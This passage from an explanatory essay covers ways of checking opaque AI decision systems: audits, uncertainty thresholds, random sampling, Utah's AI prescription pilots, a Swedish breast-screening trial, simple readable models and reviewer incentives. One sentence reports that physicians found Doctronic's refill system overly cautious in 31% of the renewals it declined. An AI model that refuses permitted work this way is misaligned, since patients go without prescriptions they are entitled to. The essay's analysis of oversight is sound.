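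An audit by group makes the same comparisons separately for each group, such as men and women. It can reveal that a model with good overall accuracy is often wrong about one group. Small groups are hard to audit, however. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 15% from one of 10%, an auditor needs about 700 people in each group, and few banks have 700 applicants who are over 60, self-employed and new to the country. Auditors also have to think of the group first and know who belongs to it. They can't show that a bank's model underrates seasonal workers if the bank doesn't record who does seasonal work.

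Buijsman discusses proposals for organisations to disclose a system's goals, the quantity it optimises, its performance and biases, and how well human oversight and appeals work. An outsider could then notice that a hospital's model predicts costs instead of illness, or that a bank's officers almost never override a score. But the organisation usually chooses which figures to publish. And if the bank reports that 10% of its decisions are wrong, Dana still doesn't know whether the decision in her case was wrong.

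### Estimates of uncertainty

Many models also estimate how likely they are to be right. The bank could have an officer decide every application that scores between 0.40 and 0.50, where a small error could change the result and the officer's time is most likely to make a difference.

This arrangement misses confident errors. Marek's estimate of 0.30 was well below his bank's threshold because a clerk had entered the wrong income, so his file would not have been sent to an officer. Estimates can also become wrong when circumstances change. In the toxic factory example, the model's estimates for scans from that postcode would be just as confident after the factory had closed.

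Guarantees about uncertainty usually hold only on average. A system that proposes a set of possible diagnoses might include the right one 95% of the time overall, but 97% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and only 77% of the time for the rest.

### Reviewing a random sample

A bank that cannot recheck every decision can recheck some at random. If a share $p$ of decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains at least one wrong decision is

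$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When 1% are wrong, each sampled decision has a 0.99 chance of being right. For a 95% chance of seeing an error, $0.99^n$ must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The bank therefore needs to review 299 decisions. The number grows quickly as errors become rarer.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including an error |
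|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer notices only 60% of them, the sample for a 1% error rate must grow from 299 to 498. A reviewer of loan decisions may notice even fewer. They can find a mistyped income by asking for payslips, but cannot look up whether someone the bank refused would have repaid.

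Sampling does almost nothing for Dana. Suppose the bank makes 100,000 decisions a year and 1,000 are wrong. A sample of 299 will contain about three of the errors, leaving about 997 uncorrected. Dana has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. If she isn't, the reviewers will find the same errors whether her refusal was right or wrong, so their results show how often the bank is wrong about applicants in general but are no evidence about her case.

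### Utah's pilot of AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah combines several of these methods. Since October 2026, the state has let an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients upload photographs of their face and answer questions about their health. The system handles only mild to moderate acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it has to choose from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Physicians check its work in three stages:

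1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For about the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

Patients also report their progress weekly, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. Nolla sends the state monthly reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and lets it share data with state-vetted outside auditors.

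None of these checks requires anyone to know why the system chose a treatment. They suit acne unusually well because a physician can look at the same photographs as the system, and patients can see within weeks or months whether their skin has improved, two advantages that loan refusals lack.

Rare dangers could still go unnoticed. If the system makes a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, the chance that such a case appears is less than 10% in the first 100 patients and 45% in the first 600. After that, physicians check only a sample. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written about Utah's pilots before this one began, raised the concern that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. Sara Gerke, a law professor, also asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review, which a state cannot waive.

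Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is an imperfect substitute for outcomes, as shown by an earlier Utah pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. After a second physician reviewed the rest, at least one of the two had considered 97% of the renewals appropriate. Many of the apparent errors were therefore cases on which physicians disagreed with each other. The physicians also thought the system was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it had declined to renew, an error that a search for dangerous prescriptions would miss.

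After seven months, physicians were still checking every Doctronic renewal. An earlier update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but most outcome measures would come in later phases, when physicians will be reviewing fewer cases.

A third company, Legion, has to meet fixed targets set by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly samples. These targets are useful, but a system that physicians disagree with 3% of the time still has about a 13% chance of passing the first one by luck.

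### Giving the model a smaller role

Buijsman thinks many of the problems with opaque models arise because the model's output is practically the final decision, and a person can only accept or override it. He therefore prefers to keep the output separate from the decision, and gives three examples of how to do this.

One example is a sepsis system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, but leaves it to doctors to decide whether a patient has the disease. Doctors base that decision on the test results, which they already know how to interpret, so they can explain a diagnosis fully. However, they may not notice if the system fails to suggest an important test. Buijsman acknowledges that this approach assumes doctors can still tell which tests a patient needs.

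Another example is a health insurer that uses a model to screen claims and automatically pays those that score highly enough. An employee reviews every other claim as a complicated case, without help from the model, and the insurer pays many of these too. If the insurer denies a claim, the person who examined it gives the claimant reasons. The insurer also regularly checks the automatic payments, because people seldom complain when they are paid by mistake.

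Dana's bank could copy this arrangement by approving high scorers automatically and letting an officer decide the rest without seeing their scores. Its decisions might be less accurate as a result. Suppose the officer decides 400 applications and is right about 75% of them, while the model would have been right about 80%. The bank then makes 100 mistakes instead of 80, but Dana can discuss her refusal with someone who had reasons for it. The officer might still guess that her score was low, since the model would otherwise have approved her.

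### A separate reader in breast screening

Buijsman's best-tested example is a breast-screening study at a hospital in Stockholm. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested whether an AI system could replace one of them. Two radiologists and the system each read scans from 55,581 women without seeing the others' results, so the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

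| Readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled for tests | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI led to 4% more detected cancers and 4% fewer recalls, although the new pair flagged more scans.

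In the trial, two radiologists discussed every flagged scan before any woman was sent for further tests, and they dismissed most of the flags. Buijsman writes that a flag from either reader led directly to further tests. But the radiologists could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area during their discussion, so the AI was less separate from the decision than he suggests. The outline didn't explain why the area looked suspicious, but it gave the radiologists something to check, and it was in the right place for all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged. The trial is good evidence that radiologists can use an opaque model well, but they might have done worse with only a yes or no from the AI.

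Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists were too quick to dismiss scans that only the AI had flagged, because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. Consistent with this, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues later reported in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged their scans than if a radiologist had. This may also be because the AI's flags were more accurate.

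The trial could not show how many cancers no reader detected, because only women with suspicious results had further tests. The researchers planned to follow the other women for almost two years. They found no significant differences between age groups, but only 41 of the women with cancer were in their forties, too few to rule out a moderate difference. They also excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the system for them.

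Later trials have generally had favourable results, though they tested different arrangements. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that used AI to sort scans by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, two read the rest, and the AI also advised the radiologists. MASAI therefore tested AI support for radiologists, not a separate AI reader.

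*Augmentation or erosion* reports that among MASAI's first 80,033 participants, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading for radiologists. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, though this could be due to chance. The interval cancer result is especially important because these cancers include those that the readers missed, whereas some of the extra cancers found by screening might never have caused harm.

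Evidence from other countries is more mixed. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women, in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. But the women were not randomly assigned. An Australian cohort study, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, found that replacing one radiologist with AI would lead to fewer recalls but also slightly fewer detected cancers. The European results may also not apply in the United States. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) note in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* that American clinics use different imaging technology, have one radiologist read each scan, and serve a diverse population.

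### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin's alternative to post-hoc explanation is to avoid opaque models for important decisions. In 2019, she argued that when data consist of meaningful facts such as age and income, simple models can usually match complex ones. Her best-known example uses three rules to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for

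- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

Rudin expected such results because, if many different models fit the same data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. An organisation should therefore look for a simple model before concluding that it needs an opaque one.

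The evidence partly supports her. The readable pneumonia model was at least as accurate as standard logistic regression, and the studies that Buijsman cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. However, one of those studies, by Bell and colleagues (2022), found that people could understand opaque models about as well as simple ones. This counts against the trade-off, but also against the assumption that people will understand a model because it is simple. Equal accuracy can also mean that nothing predicts the outcome well, as with COMPAS and the three rules, which are both wrong about a third of the time. And for scans and free text, a simple model that performs well may not exist.

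A readable model can be worth a small loss of accuracy. Suppose it makes 110 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and an opaque model makes 100. The readable model is the better choice if reading it helps people correct at least 11 more mistakes. That could happen if experts study the model before anyone uses it, as doctors did with the pneumonia rules. It is less likely if the bank only shows the formula to a busy officer, since people in the apartment experiment were worse at correcting large errors when they could see the model's formula.

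Simple models need outcome checks too, as the failures of Epic's first sepsis model illustrate.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Sampling and separate roles still depend on people looking carefully for errors. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this checking becomes more expensive as models improve. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises the problem as a paradox in which a company may rationally prefer a less reliable model because it keeps people more engaged.

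Suppose the bank pays an officer a bonus for every correct final decision, and the officer weighs that bonus against the effort of checking the model. A check earns the officer extra money only when the model is wrong and the officer notices. If the officer values the effort of a check at \$1 and catches 80% of errors, the bonus must be at least \$25 to make checking worthwhile when the model is wrong 5% of the time, \$125 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and \$1,250 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The bank has to pay this bonus for nearly every decision, because nearly every decision is correct even without a check.

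Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the cost grows without limit under any scheme that pays people only according to whether their final answers are right. Random spot checks don't help. The proof does not cover a bank that pays only for errors its officers catch. In the example with a 1% error rate, a \$125 bonus for each caught error would cost the bank an average of \$1 per decision. But the officer would earn a bonus only about once in 125 decisions, and the bank would have to know which overrides were correct.

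Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The bank would deliberately show the officer some wrong recommendations and pay a bonus for catching them. The incentive then depends on how many errors the bank plants, not on how many the model makes. If 5% of the recommendations are planted errors, a \$25 bonus is enough. The bank also knows the right answers to these cases, so it can measure how many errors the officer catches. But planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the bank can't imitate faults that nobody has discovered. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that stronger incentives improved people's results with an AI but also increased their mental effort and reduced the number of tasks they completed.

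Even a motivated reviewer can lose the skill needed to spot errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns from the AI's failures and becomes less skilled when leaving cases to it. To keep their skill from declining, the worker has to remain engaged in at least this share of cases:

$$h_{\min} = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's failure rate, $\varphi$ is the skill the worker gains from each failure they handle, and $\gamma$ is the skill they lose from each case they leave to the AI. If $\varphi$ is ten times $\gamma$, the worker has to stay engaged in 50% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 1% of the time. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. People can also learn by checking correct answers, which lowers the required share, but the share still rises as the AI improves unless a correct answer teaches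 them as much as a failure.

A separate AI reader preserves some of this practice. The radiologists in Stockholm read every scan before they could see the AI's result, so they still had to look for cancers themselves. But if hospitals replace one of the two radiologists with AI, radiologists will have half as many of these readings to learn from.
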